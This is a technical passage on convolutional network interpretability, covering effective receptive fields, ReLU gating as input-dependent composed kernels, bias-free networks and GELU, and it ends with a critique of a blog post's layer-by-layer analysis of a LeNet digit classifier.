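The networks learned a task that depends on tiny details faster with even kernels. They had to classify an 8×8 square at a random place in a photograph as black or red. Kim and colleagues trained them from scratch five times and counted the epochs (passes through the training data) until test accuracy first exceeded 90%. ResNet-101 needed 28.2 epochs on average with its original kernels and 10.2 with even ones. The other two networks also passed 90% at least 13 epochs sooner with even kernels.

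### Depth and width in ResNets

Kim and colleagues studied nine networks from PyTorch's torchvision library. These were ResNets, Wide ResNets (which have more channels) and ResNeXts (which split the channels of their 3×3 convolutions into groups). The researchers fitted a Gaussian to the field of the central position in the last 7×7 map. The table compares the Gaussian's horizontal standard deviation with a prediction from the equal-weight formula in the previous section. The prediction assumes that every route passes through all the convolutions.

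| Network | Theoretical field | Predicted σ | Measured σ | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 435 | 54 | 77 | 69.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 899 | 77 | 96 | 73.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 427 | 51 | 65 | 76.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 971 | 74 | 60 | 77.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 1,451 | 89 | 61 | 78.3% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 427 | 51 | 71 | 77.6% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 971 | 74 | 78 | 79.3% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 427 | 51 | 58 | 78.5% |
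| Wide ResNet-101 | 971 | 74 | 57 | 78.8% |

(The theoretical fields of ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 are 56 pixels smaller than the figures given earlier, because torchvision applies the stride in a later layer of each block.)

From ResNet-50 to ResNet-152, the predicted width grows by 74%, while the measured width shrinks slightly. Image size alone can't explain this plateau. Although the image is only 224 pixels wide and the fitted curve at σ = 60 is still at 18% of its peak at the nearest edges, the same fit gave 96 pixels for ResNet-34. Skip connections are a more likely reason. If the added blocks make only small corrections to the signal that bypasses them, most of the gradient flows through the shorter paths.

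*Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* (Lee, Lee and Kang, 2026) measured how the field grows inside ResNet-50. Lee and colleagues used absolute gradients on all 5,000 validation images of COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and took the standard deviation at the centre of each of the network's four stages. On average, it grew by a factor of 2.29 from one stage to the next. They consider this close to 2, the factor by which the stride, or spacing of units, grows. Over three steps, however, growth by 2.29 gives a field 50% wider than growth by 2. The equal-weight formula for the torchvision version predicts factors of 2.1, 2.5 and 1.6. These average 2.05 but depend on the number of blocks in each stage, so agreement with the stride is partly a coincidence of this architecture.

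### Large kernels

Larger kernels might widen the effective receptive field even if extra depth barely does. A 31-wide kernel with equal weights contributes a variance of (31² − 1)/12 = 80, as much as 120 layers of equally weighted 3-wide kernels at the same resolution. It adds only as much to the theoretical field as 15 such layers.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022) built RepLKNet on this idea in *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31*. They limited computation by using depthwise convolutions, which apply one kernel to each channel, and 1×1 layers, which mix the channels. Increasing the kernel widths in the four stages from 3 to 31, 29, 27 and 13 raised computation by only 18.6%. In their pictures, the effective receptive fields of ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 are almost the same, while that of RepLKNet with 31-wide kernels is much larger. This agrees with the fitted widths that Kim and colleagues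 report.

Large kernels worked better in networks that also had skip connections and small kernels. Ding and colleagues replaced the 3×3 depthwise kernels of MobileNet V2, a small classifier, with 13×13 kernels. ImageNet accuracy rose from 71.8% to 72.5% with skip connections but fell from 68.7% to 54.0% without them. In the version with skip connections, adding a parallel 3×3 kernel during training and merging it into the large one afterwards raised accuracy to 73.2%. They suggest that skip connections make the network behave like a collection of models with different receptive fields, so it can take in a large area without losing small patterns.

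Even larger kernels seem to help less. According to *Large Separable Kernel Attention* (2023), the paper introducing SLaK, a later network, found that RepLKNet's performance levels off when its kernels grow beyond 31. SLaK instead combines 51×5 and 5×51 kernels.

### Fields that adapt to the data

The clearest evidence that training fits the effective receptive field to the task comes from outside image classification. In *Scalable data-driven modeling of microstructure evolution*, Lan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained convolutional networks to predict how crystal grains grow in a simulated metal. Each output pixel is the predicted state of one point after a fixed time. The average effective field, cut off at 1% of the largest gradient, was 12.3 pixels across and covered 9.7% of the area of the 35×35 theoretical field.

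The field changed shape with the input. It was narrow and elongated along the boundary between two grains, and broader where several grains met. In a version that also took temperature as an input, the field was wider in hot regions, where boundaries move faster. Averaging over all positions removes these differences.

Lan and colleagues then trained networks of increasing depth to predict 10, 100 or 1,000 simulation steps ahead. The effective field grew with the theoretical field at first, then levelled off. The limit was higher for longer predictions, which depend on a larger neighbourhood. Since all three groups used the same architectures, the difference must come from the task. These networks use a smooth alternative to ReLU and have no subsampling, so the numbers don't apply to classifiers.

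Zhang and colleagues argue that the effective field also depends on the order in which layers widen it. They inserted the same large-kernel modules at different places in a network that finds small targets in infrared images. The five versions had identical operations and numbers of parameters, but visibly different effective fields. Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences to the nonlinear steps between layers, but strides could produce the same effect in a linear network, because a kernel covers more pixels when it acts on a coarser map.

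Zhang and colleagues also compared three schedules on a set of 1,000 infrared images, scoring each by the overlap between predicted and true targets divided by their combined area (IoU). Widening the receptive field step by step gave 68.2%, narrowing it gave 67.2%, and widening then narrowing it gave 72.1%. They describe the first two schedules as incomplete versions of the third, so the gain may come partly from the additional steps.

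### Does a larger field improve classification?

Kim and colleagues take their table as evidence against the conjecture by Araujo, Norris and Sim that links field size to accuracy. Across the nine networks, the correlation between measured width and accuracy is −0.57. Without ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, it is 0.13. However, the networks differ in more than field size, and all nine have fields that reach across much of the image, so the results don't cover fields that are too small.

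Ding and colleagues come closer to a controlled test, because they vary the kernel size within one architecture. Going from the smallest to the largest kernels in RepLKNet raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.96 percentage points. It also raised mean IoU by 3.12 points on ADE20K, where the network labels every pixel of a scene. They believe the larger effective field is the main reason, but they also found that large kernels make networks rely more on shape and less on texture. Either change could explain the gains, and the larger kernels also add 10.4% more parameters.

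A wider kernel can also reduce accuracy, as it does in MobileNet V2 without skip connections. Ding and colleagues cite the earlier Local Relation Network, which improved with windows up to 7×7 but got worse at 9×9. Its accuracy dropped from 75.7% to 68.4% with windows as large as the feature map.

In the grain-growth experiments, prediction error fell steeply with network size until the effective field reached its limit, and slowly after that. If classifiers behave similarly, a larger field helps only while the network is missing information it needs, which might explain how these results fit together. An object's class is often recognisable from part of the image, whereas labelling a pixel may require distant context. In MobileNet V2, enlarging only the last stage's kernels from 3×3 to 13×13 raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.2 points but raised mean IoU on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes,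 by 2.3 points.

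## How ReLU makes the composed kernel depend on the input

In a ReLU network, the gradient of a unit with respect to a single image is the exact kernel that the layers together apply to that image. Applying this kernel to the image and adding a constant gives the unit's value. The kernel changes whenever a change in the image switches a relevant ReLU on or off, so each unit has a large family of kernels.

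### ReLU as a gate

One can write ReLU as a multiplication:

ReLU(z) = g(z) · z, with g(z) = 1 if z > 0 and g(z) = 0 otherwise

The factor g is the gate. For a whole layer, the gates form a matrix G with these ones and zeros on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. If W1, W2 and W3 are the layers' weights in matrix form, a network with two hidden layers computes

f(x) = W3 G2 (W2 G1 (W1 x + b1) + b2) + b3

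Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, give the general formula for any number of layers. Multiplying out the brackets gives f(x) = W(x)x + b(x), where

W(x) = W3 G2 W2 G1 W1

b(x) = b3 + W3 G2 b2 + W3 G2 W2 G1 b1

Each row of W(x), arranged as an image, is the gated composed kernel of one output unit. Setting every gate to 1 gives the ungated composed kernel. For a fixed activation pattern, each path contributes a product that includes one weight from every layer, so the outputs are polynomials in the network's parameters with degree equal to the number of layers, as *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (2025) shows.

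W(x) is also the Jacobian at x if no ReLU has an input of exactly zero. A small enough change to the pixels then leaves every gate unchanged, so near x the network's output is W(x) times the input plus a constant. One backward pass from a unit therefore computes its gated composed kernel.

A ReLU has no derivative when its input is exactly zero, because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 there. *LipBaB* (2021), which presents a method for bounding how fast a network's output can change, treats the Jacobian as undefined in that case. This is slightly too strict, because kinks can cancel. For example, ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) equals z everywhere, so its derivative at zero is 1, although software that treats both ReLUs as off there would return 0. ReLU inputs are rarely exactly zero for photographs, but in a network without biases they are zero on every blank patch.

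### Regions with a constant kernel

W(x) and b(x) are the same for all images with the same activation pattern. Each gate adds the condition that a linear function of the pixels is positive or that it isn't, which limits the images to one side of a flat boundary. The images that share a pattern therefore form a polytope, a region with flat sides, which *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) calls the region of validity of the linear map. Polytopes are convex, so if two images have the same pattern, every blend of the two also has it. The digit classifier has 4,704 + 1,600 + 120 + 84 = 6,508 ReLU units, so 6,508 conditions define each polytope.

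Hein and colleagues use these regions to explain why classifiers can be very confident about inputs unlike anything in their training data. They consider an image x multiplied by a growing number α. There are finitely many regions, all convex, so αx stays in a single region once α is large enough. In that region the scores are αWx + b, so the gaps between them grow linearly with α, and the probability the network assigns to one class approaches 1. They prove this for almost every direction, under the mild condition that no two rows of W are identical. Real images have a limited range of pixel values, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly.

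### The absolute-value example

A network with two input pixels, two hidden channels and no biases is the smallest example that shows what the gates do. With k = (1, −1), the hidden channels compute ReLU(k·x) and ReLU(−k·x), and the output is their sum.

| Image x | k·x | Hidden values | Gated composed kernel | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2 | 2, 0 | (1, −1) | 2 |
| (1, 3) | −2 | 0, 2 | (−1, 1) | 2 |
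| (2, 2) | 0 | 0, 0 | none (kink) | 0 |

The gated kernel is k when the first pixel is brighter and −k when the second is, so the output is |k·x|, the contrast between the two pixels. The ungated composed kernel is k − k = (0, 0), which wrongly suggests that the output does not depend on the image. The cancellation in the InceptionV1 boundary detector works the same way.

No other fixed kernel would give the correct output for every input either. A linear function that gives 2 for both (3, 1) and (1, 3) has to give 4 for their sum, (4, 4), but the true output there is 0.

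Ignoring the gates can also exaggerate a connection. If the output subtracts the second hidden channel instead of adding it, the output equals k·x for every image, so the correct kernel is k. Composing the kernels without the gates gives k − (−k) = 2k.

Averaging the gated kernels over many images does not recover the lost connection in the example. With one hidden ReLU layer, the average is the ungated sum with each hidden channel's term multiplied by the share of images that activate that channel. If each of the two channels is active half the time, the average is ½k − ½k = 0. Averaging absolute values gives (1, 1), which shows that both pixels matter but not that the unit compares them. Seeing the comparison requires keeping the two kernels separate.

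Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, use the absolute value function to show what ReLU networks can learn exactly. A network trained on an interval that contains the function's kink extrapolates far outside that interval almost without error. A network trained on x² can't do this, because it can only approximate a curve with straight pieces.

### A different kernel at every position

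A convolution layer applies the same weights everywhere, but its gates depend on what is in each part of the image. Write g(h, j) for the gate of hidden channel h at position j. The composition rule for the upper unit at position i becomes

u(o, c, m; i) = Σ w2(o, h, a) · g(h, s2·i + a) · w1(h, c, b), over all h and all pairs (a, b) with s1·a + b = m

The gate is the only new factor. It leaves out the copies of the lower kernels that belong to switched-off units, so the result depends on i.

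Take the lower kernel (1, 0, −1) and the upper kernel (1, 2, 1) from the earlier example, both with stride 1, and put a ReLU between them. On the pixels 9, 8, 6, 2, 1, 4, 7, the lower layer computes 3, 6, 5, −2, −6, and ReLU sets the last two to zero. The upper layer has three units:

| Upper unit | Gates below it | Gated composed kernel | Output | Output without ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | on, on, on | (1, 2, 0, −2, −1) | 20 | 20 |
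| 1 | on, on, off | (1, 2, −1, −2, 0) | 16 | 14 |
| 2 | on, off, off | (1, 0, −1, 0, 0) | 5 | −5 |

The three units are in the same channel and share the same weights, but each applies a different kernel to its five pixels. For the last unit, the ungated kernel gives an output with the wrong sign.

*On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) defines a convolutional network's activation pattern as one state per unit, not per channel. The digit classifier's second convolution has 16 ungated composed kernels if we treat pooling as an average, but up to 1,600 gated ones for each image. A picture of a gated kernel has to include the image and position that the kernel belongs to.

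The kernels depend on the image's content, not on its coordinates. If the image shifts by the layer's stride (in pixels), the gates shift with it, and each unit has the kernel its neighbour had before. Identical patches in different places also have identical kernels. Near the border, padding can break both patterns.

A closed gate removes every path through its unit, and these paths start from all the pixels in that unit's theoretical receptive field. In the digit classifier, a closed gate in the first convolution removes a 5×5 patch of contributions from the kernels above, and one in the second convolution can remove a 14×14 patch. The patch usually keeps some nonzero weights, because neighbouring units and other channels still contribute to the same pixels. In the one-dimensional example, closing only the middle gate changes the kernel from (1, 2, 0, −2, −1) to (1, 0, 0, 0, −1). If the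 copies of the lower kernel don't overlap, the closed gate's whole patch becomes zero. With a stride of 3 in the lower layer, closing the middle gate gives (1, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, −1).

### Max pooling as a choice

Max pooling has no single kernel, but for a given image it can be written as a matrix whose rows each have a 1 at the position of the block's largest value and zeros elsewhere. The product for W(x) includes this matrix along with the gates. For two values, max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b), so selecting the largest value is also a kind of gating. Each 2×2 block adds three conditions to the region where W(x) is constant, because the selected value must exceed the other three.

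Two-wide average pooling after the kernel (1, 0, −1) gave the blurred kernel (½, ½, −½, −½). Max pooling gives (1, 0, −1, 0) if the first value is larger and (0, 1, 0, −1) if the second is. The blurred kernel is the mean of these two, so average pooling is a reasonable substitute if each value is the larger one equally often. For any one image, though, the max-pooling kernel is sharper, and its nonzero weights are twice as large.

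In the digit classifier, max pooling follows ReLU, but the reverse order would give the same result because ReLU never reverses the ranking of two values. If the largest of the four inputs to a pooling block is positive, pooling selects it, its gate is on, and the other three gates don't affect the result. If all four are negative, ReLU sets them all to zero, and the block contributes nothing whichever one is selected. Each block is therefore in one of five states. A unit in the second convolution draws on 25 blocks in each of six channels, which allows at most 5^150 combinations, or about 7 × 10^104. The actual number may be smaller because the same 196 pixels determine the states of all 150 blocks.

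### The bias term

Multiplying an image by its gated composed kernel can give a different value from the unit's output because the product leaves out b(x). Suppose both hidden channels in the absolute-value example have a bias of −1, so that small contrasts don't activate them. For x = (3, 1), the first hidden channel computes 2 − 1 = 1 and the second is off. The output is 1, while W(x)x is still 2 and b(x) is −1. For x = (2, 2), both gates are off and b(x) is 0. The biases are fixed, but each reaches the output only through open gates, so b(x) varies with the image.

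Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, write b(x) as a sum over all the biases in the network, each multiplied by the derivative of the output with respect to it. In a convolutional network, these terms form a map for each channel, and each point of the map stands for the group of pixels that its unit responds to. The sum has to include the constants from batch normalisation, which Srinivas and Fleuret observed are often much larger than the ordinary biases.

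"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" uses f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) as an example of a misleading gradient. At x = 2, the ReLU is off, so the gradient is zero and a picture of it would be blank. The output is still 1, which comes entirely from the constant term.

They also prove that no map with one number per pixel can avoid this problem in general. A linear function of D pixels has D weights and a constant, or D + 1 numbers. A map that is the same throughout a linear region has only D numbers, so in general one can't recover the output from the map and the image.

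*FullGrad*, the picture that Srinivas and Fleuret build from these terms, doesn't add up to the output either, because they take absolute values and rescale each map before summing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods, says that FullGrad matches the output exactly, but that is true of the original terms, not the published picture.

### Networks without biases

Removing every bias makes b(x) zero, so the gated composed kernel accounts for the whole output. Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019) did this for image-denoising networks in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*. They also removed the additive constants from batch normalisation but kept its scaling.

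They removed the biases because, in denoisers that had them, b(x) was small at the noise levels used in training but grew very rapidly above them, and the results got much worse at those higher levels. The bias-free versions performed about as well within the training range and far better outside it. For example, both versions of a 20-layer network were trained on noise with a standard deviation of at most 10, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. At a standard deviation of 90, the ordinary network failed, while the bias-free one matched the best methods of the time. The same pattern appeared in three other architectures.

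Mohan and colleagues say they don't fully understand why removing biases works so well. One likely factor is that a bias-free ReLU network satisfies f(αx) = αf(x) for every α ≥ 0, because multiplying all values by a positive number leaves every gate unchanged. The network therefore applies the same linear map to noisy images that are scaled copies of each other. They say that biases break this property because scaling can flip gates, but b(x) breaks it even if no gate flips. In the example with biases of −1, doubling (3, 1) to (6, 2) leaves the gates unchanged but raises the output from 1 to 3 instead of 2.

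A bias-free network can follow the scaling rule without being linear. The absolute-value example has no biases, and reversing the sign of its input leaves its output unchanged. Mohan and colleagues' description of bias-free networks as "strictly linear" is true only for a fixed activation pattern.

For a denoiser, each row of W(x) is a filter that computes one clean pixel as a weighted sum of noisy ones. The filters pictured differ from pixel to pixel. In an even area they average over a broad patch, and near an edge they average over pixels on one side of it. They also widen as the noise increases, and the wider average cancels more of the noise. The weights in each filter sum to one, so the filter is a kind of local average, although some weights are negative. The architecture doesn't enforce this sum, so the networks must have learned it.

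Mohan and colleagues looked at all the rows together and found that W(x) is close to a projection, keeping a few patterns and removing almost everything else. These patterns resemble features of the input image and contain nearly all of the clean image. Their effective number falls roughly in inverse proportion to the noise level, so at high noise the network retains only the coarsest structure.

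This analysis is local, as they acknowledge, since a small change to the image can flip gates and alter the filters. The gain in robustness is also limited. On images that were both blurred and noisy, the bias-free networks worked at new noise levels but not with new amounts of blur. *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (2026) applies the bias-free design to a compact modern network. Most of the recent denoisers it is compared with either require the noise level as an input or are 15 to 39 times larger.

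### Smooth activation functions

Many newer networks replace ReLU with a smooth function. The most common is GELU, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, define as

GELU(z) = z · Φ(z)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. GELU still has the form of an input times a gate, but the gate takes every value between 0 and 1. It also changes whenever z changes, which adds a second term to the slope:

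GELU′(z) = Φ(z) + z · φ(z)

Here φ is the height of the normal curve at z. With ReLU, the gate and the slope are the same number. With GELU they are not:

| z | Gate | GELU(z) | Slope | Slope × z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.16 | −0.16 | −0.08 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.01 | 3.04 |

The gated linear form therefore gives two different matrices. Multiplying the layers together with the gates held at their current values gives a matrix that reproduces the output, apart from the biases. The other matrix is the Jacobian, which describes how the output responds to small changes in the input but doesn't reproduce the output itself. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest counting the difference as an extra bias, so that the terms again add up to the output. For a single GELU, this bias is −z²φ(z), or −0.24 at z = 1.

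GELU also leaves no regions with a constant kernel. Hendrycks and Gimpel describe it as curved at all points, and although its curvature is zero at z = ±√2, it is not zero over any interval. With GELU in place of ReLU, the output of the absolute-value example is t · erf(t/√2), where t = k·x and erf is the error function, a smooth S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. Rocha and colleagues derive this formula for a pair of opposite GELU units. Holding the gates fixed gives the kernel erf(t/√2) · k, which is 0.95k at t = 2 and 0.38k at t = 0.5. As the contrast changes sign, the kernel changes gradually from k through zero to −k instead of switching abruptly.

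*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) applies the fixed-gate method to language models, which use GELU or similar functions. Golden treats the gates and other nonlinear factors, such as attention weights, as constants when computing gradients. The resulting matrices reproduce the model's output with a relative error of about one in a million, while the ordinary Jacobian has a far larger error. The matrices are valid only for the exact input that produced them.

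Reproducing one output is a weak test, however, because infinitely many matrices turn any given nonzero input into the right output. One of Golden's models multiplies two functions of the same input, and he holds one factor fixed and lets the other vary. Holding different factors fixed would give another matrix with the same output. For ReLU, the matrix must be the Jacobian, because W(x) also has to give the right output for all nearby images. A fixed-gate matrix for GELU isn't guaranteed to do this, so a picture of it depends partly on which factors are held fixed.

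### Gating and predicted kernels

Some networks explicitly vary their kernels with the input. In a kernel prediction network, a design common in denoising, one part computes weights from the image and another part applies them, often with a different kernel for each pixel. *Multiplicative Interactions and Where to Find Them* treats such networks and gating as members of one family, in which parts of the network multiply each other's outputs. Earlier theoretical work had ranked gating lowest in this family and full weight prediction highest.

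In *Is Kernel Prediction More Powerful than Gating in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Muller (2024) casts doubt on this ranking by showing, by construction, that gating combined with fixed layers is equivalent to predicting weights. For example, suppose a network predicts a 3×3 kernel for each pixel of a grey image. A fixed convolution with nine channels can instead make nine copies of the image, each shifted to one of the nine kernel positions. Gates then multiply each copy, pixel by pixel, by the predicted weight for that position, and a fixed 1×1 layer adds the copies. This gives the same result without changing any layer's kernel.

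The gates in this construction can take any value, and a separate part of the network computes them. A ReLU gate is always 0 or 1 and depends on the number it multiplies. A ReLU network can therefore only include or exclude fixed paths, so the equivalence doesn't extend to it directly. The filters Mohan and colleagues found show that this selection of paths can still produce kernels adapted to each pixel, even though no part of the network outputs kernels.

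Equivalence also doesn't guarantee that training will find the right weights. Muller reports that gating layers trained with a variant of the standard method can learn to imitate weight prediction. For kernel prediction networks in denoising, his version with fixed layers and gates needs less memory.

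## A layer-by-layer analysis of a small digit classifier

The digit classifier is small enough that one can compute the gated composed kernel of every unit for a given image. Molina did this with a LeNet trained on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. His account is a personal blog post from April 2026 that has not been peer-reviewed. The ideas and original code date from 2019 and 2020. He credits Claude Code, an AI programming assistant, with helping to rework the code, make the pictures and write much of the prose. Claude Code also identified the link between his composed kernels and saliency maps, which are gradient pictures.

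### The procedure

The analysis takes two passes through the network. The first runs an image x as usual and stores the gates:

```
z1 = conv1(x)       g1 = (z1 > 0)    a1 = pool(g1 * z1)
z2 = conv2(a1)      g2 = (z2 > 0)    a2 = pool(g2 * z2)
z3 = full1(a2)      g3 = (z3 > 0)    a3 = g3 * z3
z4 = full2(a3)      g4 = (z4 > 0)    a4 = g4 * z4
scores = full3(a4)
```

The second pass composes the kernels upwards. Molina does this by placing shifted copies of the lower kernels with a transposed convolution and leaving out the copies that belong to closed gates. A simpler program gives the same numbers. It sends 1,024 test images through the network, each with one pixel set to 1 and the rest to 0, while the stored gates stay fixed and all biases are off:

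```
K1 = conv1(pixels)    A1 = pool(g1 * K1)
K2 = conv2(A1)        A2 = pool(g2 * K2)
K3 = full1(A2)        A3 = g3 * K3
K4 = full2(A3)        A4 = g4 * K4
K5 = full3(A4)
```

With the gates fixed, the network is linear, so a unit's response to a single bright pixel is that pixel's weight in the unit's kernel. Arranging a unit's 1,024 responses as a 32×32 image gives its gated composed kernel, with zeros outside its receptive field. If pool takes maxima rather than averages, the first pass also has to store the position of the maximum in each block, and the second pass has to select the same positions.

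Navarrete Michelini, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *A Tour of Convolutional Networks Guided by Linear Interpreters*, also run a second set of images through a network with frozen gates. To recover the constant term b(x), they keep the gates frozen, leave the biases on, and input an image of zeros.

The last step is to display the results. Each convolution channel has an activation map, which shows where its pattern occurs in the image and how strongly. In convolutions after the first, a channel's kernel can vary by position, so Molina shows the kernel at the position where the activation is strongest. A unit in a fully connected layer has only one activation and one kernel.

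For larger networks, composing all the kernels explicitly takes too much memory. AlexNet's fifth convolution has 256 channels of 13×13 units, each with a field of 163×163 pixels in three colours, which comes to 3.4 billion weights for one image. Molina therefore recommends backpropagating from one unit at a time.

### What appears at each layer

The six channels of the first convolution are small edge or gradient detectors. No ReLU comes before them, so their kernels are the same for every image and position, and only the activation maps change.

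The 16 channels of the second convolution show larger oriented features, which Molina describes as arcs, corners and crossings. Their kernels are the first to depend on the image, because closed gates in the first layer remove parts of them.

All 120 units in the first fully connected layer have kernels that cover the full 32×32 image, and many of these kernels resemble parts of digit strokes. Molina doesn't describe the next layer, which has 84 units. Each of the ten output units has a full-size template for its digit.

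Some independent evidence supports the analysis of the lower layers. Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, fed a million random patterns to a small MNIST classifier and averaged the patterns, weighting each by a unit's response. This recovers an approximate linear filter for the unit without using the classifier's weights. The classifier's first two convolutions had the same receptive field sizes as the ones here, 5×5 and 14×14, and the recovered filters showed structure such as oriented edges.

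The labels "arc" and "corner" are still one person's reading of pictures. The circuits researchers tested their curve detectors with drawn strokes, but Molina did not test his labels this way. His choice of position also favours clear pictures. In a network without biases, a first-layer gate is open only if the lower kernel has a positive dot product with its patch of the image. Every copy of a lower kernel that survives in the gated kernel is therefore positively correlated with the image before the upper weight multiplies it. At the position of strongest activation, copies with positive upper weights dominate the result, so the picture tends to look like the stroke at that position, and an arc in the kernel may come partly from an arc in the digit.

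### Gated and ungated templates

Molina also composed the ten output kernels while ignoring every ReLU. He reports that each of these ungated templates resembles its digit, although the network stores none of its weights as a 32×32 picture. With average pooling, each template is a weighted sum of 400 terms, which are 16 fixed patterns of 16×16 pixels, each placed in 25 positions.

The gated templates change with the input. A channel may be active for one digit and inactive for another, so an image of a 3 and an image of an 8 give two different sets of ten templates. Each template in a set is a sum of the same 84 units' kernels with different weights, so closing one unit's gate removes its kernel from all ten. Molina lets readers switch between digits and compare the pictures, but he doesn't measure how much the template for a given class varies from one image to the next.

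A template's resemblance to a digit is also an incomplete guide to what decides the answer. The network chooses 7 over 1 if the score for 7 is higher, and in a network without biases the gap between the two is

score(7) − score(1) = (u(7) − u(1)) · x

where u(7) and u(1) are the gated templates for the image x. Anything the two templates have in common cancels. To find out why the network preferred one digit to another, it is better to display the difference between their templates than either template alone.

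### The numerical check

Molina checked his method by computing each layer's activations in three ways. He composed the kernels and multiplied them by the image, did the same with gradients from PyTorch's automatic differentiation, and ran the network forwards. He also compared the composed kernels with the gradients directly. The differences at the central position of each layer, in millionths, were:

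| Layer | Composition and gradient | Composition and forward pass | Gradient and forward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Pooling 1 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Convolution 2 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| Pooling 2 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Fully connected 1 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Fully connected 2 | 0.07 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Fully connected 3 | 0.12 | 0.95 | 1.91 |

These differences are almost certainly absolute rather than relative, though he doesn't specify. More than half of the nonzero values match powers of two to the three digits he gives, including the largest, which matches 2⁻¹⁹. Differences between binary numbers of limited precision often have this form, while ratios rarely do. Neighbouring single-precision numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.95 millionths apart, so the largest difference would be two rounding steps for a score in that range.

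This close agreement seems to conflict with two simplifications that Molina lists at the end of his post. He ignores biases and treats max pooling as averaging. In an ordinary LeNet, either one would produce errors far larger than a few millionths.

The evidence about biases is clearest at the first convolution, which has no gates or pooling below it, so its output is the kernel times the patch plus the bias. The reported gap between kernel times patch and forward pass is 0.06 millionths. In PyTorch, this layer's biases start at random values of up to 0.2, about three million times as large. The forward pass must therefore have had no biases, or Molina must have subtracted them. In the pooling rows, the reported gaps are far smaller than the usual difference between a block's maximum and its average, so the composition and the forward pass must have pooled in the same way.

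The agreement can thus hold for a LeNet with average pooling and no biases. Molina doesn't say whether he trained such a network or altered an ordinary one afterwards. If he altered one, his pictures show a different network rather than the one he trained, possibly with different gates, since removing a bias can flip a gate. He also doesn't report the accuracy of the network used in the check.

Comparing the composition with the gradient is less informative on this point. A gradient contains no constant term, so the two would agree even in a network with biases, as long as they used the same gates and pooling. Both multiply the same weights and gates, so their agreement shows that the code is correct, but not whether "arc" or "stroke" describes a unit well.

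Leaving out biases could matter in an ordinary LeNet. *Instance-wise Linearization of Neural Network for Model Interpretation* (2023) splits the predictions of trained networks into W(x)x and b(x) and finds that both parts have a relatively large effect in LeNet-5 and AlexNet. In the other networks tested, b(x) dominates. Training without biases avoids the problem and, according to *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021), lowers top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct label is among the five highest-scoring labels) only marginally.

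### Does the network match templates?

Molina concludes from the ungated LeNet templates that "classification is template matching". On this view, the network takes the dot product of the image with each of ten templates and picks the digit with the largest result.

If the templates are fixed, this describes a linear classifier. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) trains one on MNIST with its biases set to zero. Each class score is a weighted sum of the pixels, and its gradient is the same for every image. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (2018) treats a linear convolutional network of any depth as a single linear predictor.

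Published error rates show how far fixed templates can go. The figures below come from LeCun and Cortes, in *The MNIST Database of handwritten digits*, except for logistic regression, a common way of training a linear classifier, which Borji and Lin tested:

| Method | Test error |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 12.0% |
| Linear classifier, slant removed from the digits | 8.4% |
| Logistic regression | 7.5% |
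| Nearest neighbours (two versions) | 5.0% and 3.1% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.95% |
| LeNet-5, with distorted copies added to the training set | 0.8% |

When trained without the distorted copies, the 1998 version of LeNet-5 makes 95 errors on the 10,000 test images, while the linear classifiers make between about 750 and 1,200. Fixed templates are therefore enough to classify roughly nine digits in ten, but they can't explain the network's performance on the rest. Borji and Lin's small modern network does about as well as LeNet-5, with an error of 0.8%. Molina doesn't report how many digits his ungated templates classify correctly. They probably do no better than a linear classifier trained directly for the task, because training optimised them for use with the gates.

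A fixed template has trouble with digits that people write in several ways. Suppose the template for 1 gives high scores to both left-leaning and right-leaning strokes. An X contains both strokes, so its score is the sum of their scores minus the contribution from where they cross. The X therefore tends to score higher than either form of the 1. A network with gates can respond to each stroke separately and use other units to lower the score when both are present.

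Using more templates improves accuracy. The nearest-neighbour method uses all 60,000 training images as templates and classifies a digit by the labels of the closest ones. With plain pixel distance, it still makes at least three times as many errors as LeNet-5. Versions that allow the edges in the stored images to shift reach error rates of 0.54% and 0.52%. Template matching can therefore be about as accurate as a convolutional network, but only if the templates adapt to the image.

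Gated templates adapt to each image, which suggests the weaker claim that the network matches each image against templates built for it. *Mad Max* (2018) describes deep networks in general as banks of such templates, plus biases. The claim is correct but almost uninformative, because it fits a ReLU network with random weights as well as a trained one. It becomes informative only if we also measure how stable the templates are, for example by testing accuracy on new images when the gates come from another image of the same digit.

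Resemblance to digits is also poor evidence that a template works. Borji and Lin gave a million images of random noise to their MNIST network and averaged the ones it assigned to each class. For the digits 0 to 7, the averages are easy to recognise. They did the same for logistic regression, and those averages don't look like digits. They then classified the test images by their dot product with various sets of templates:

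| Templates | Accuracy |
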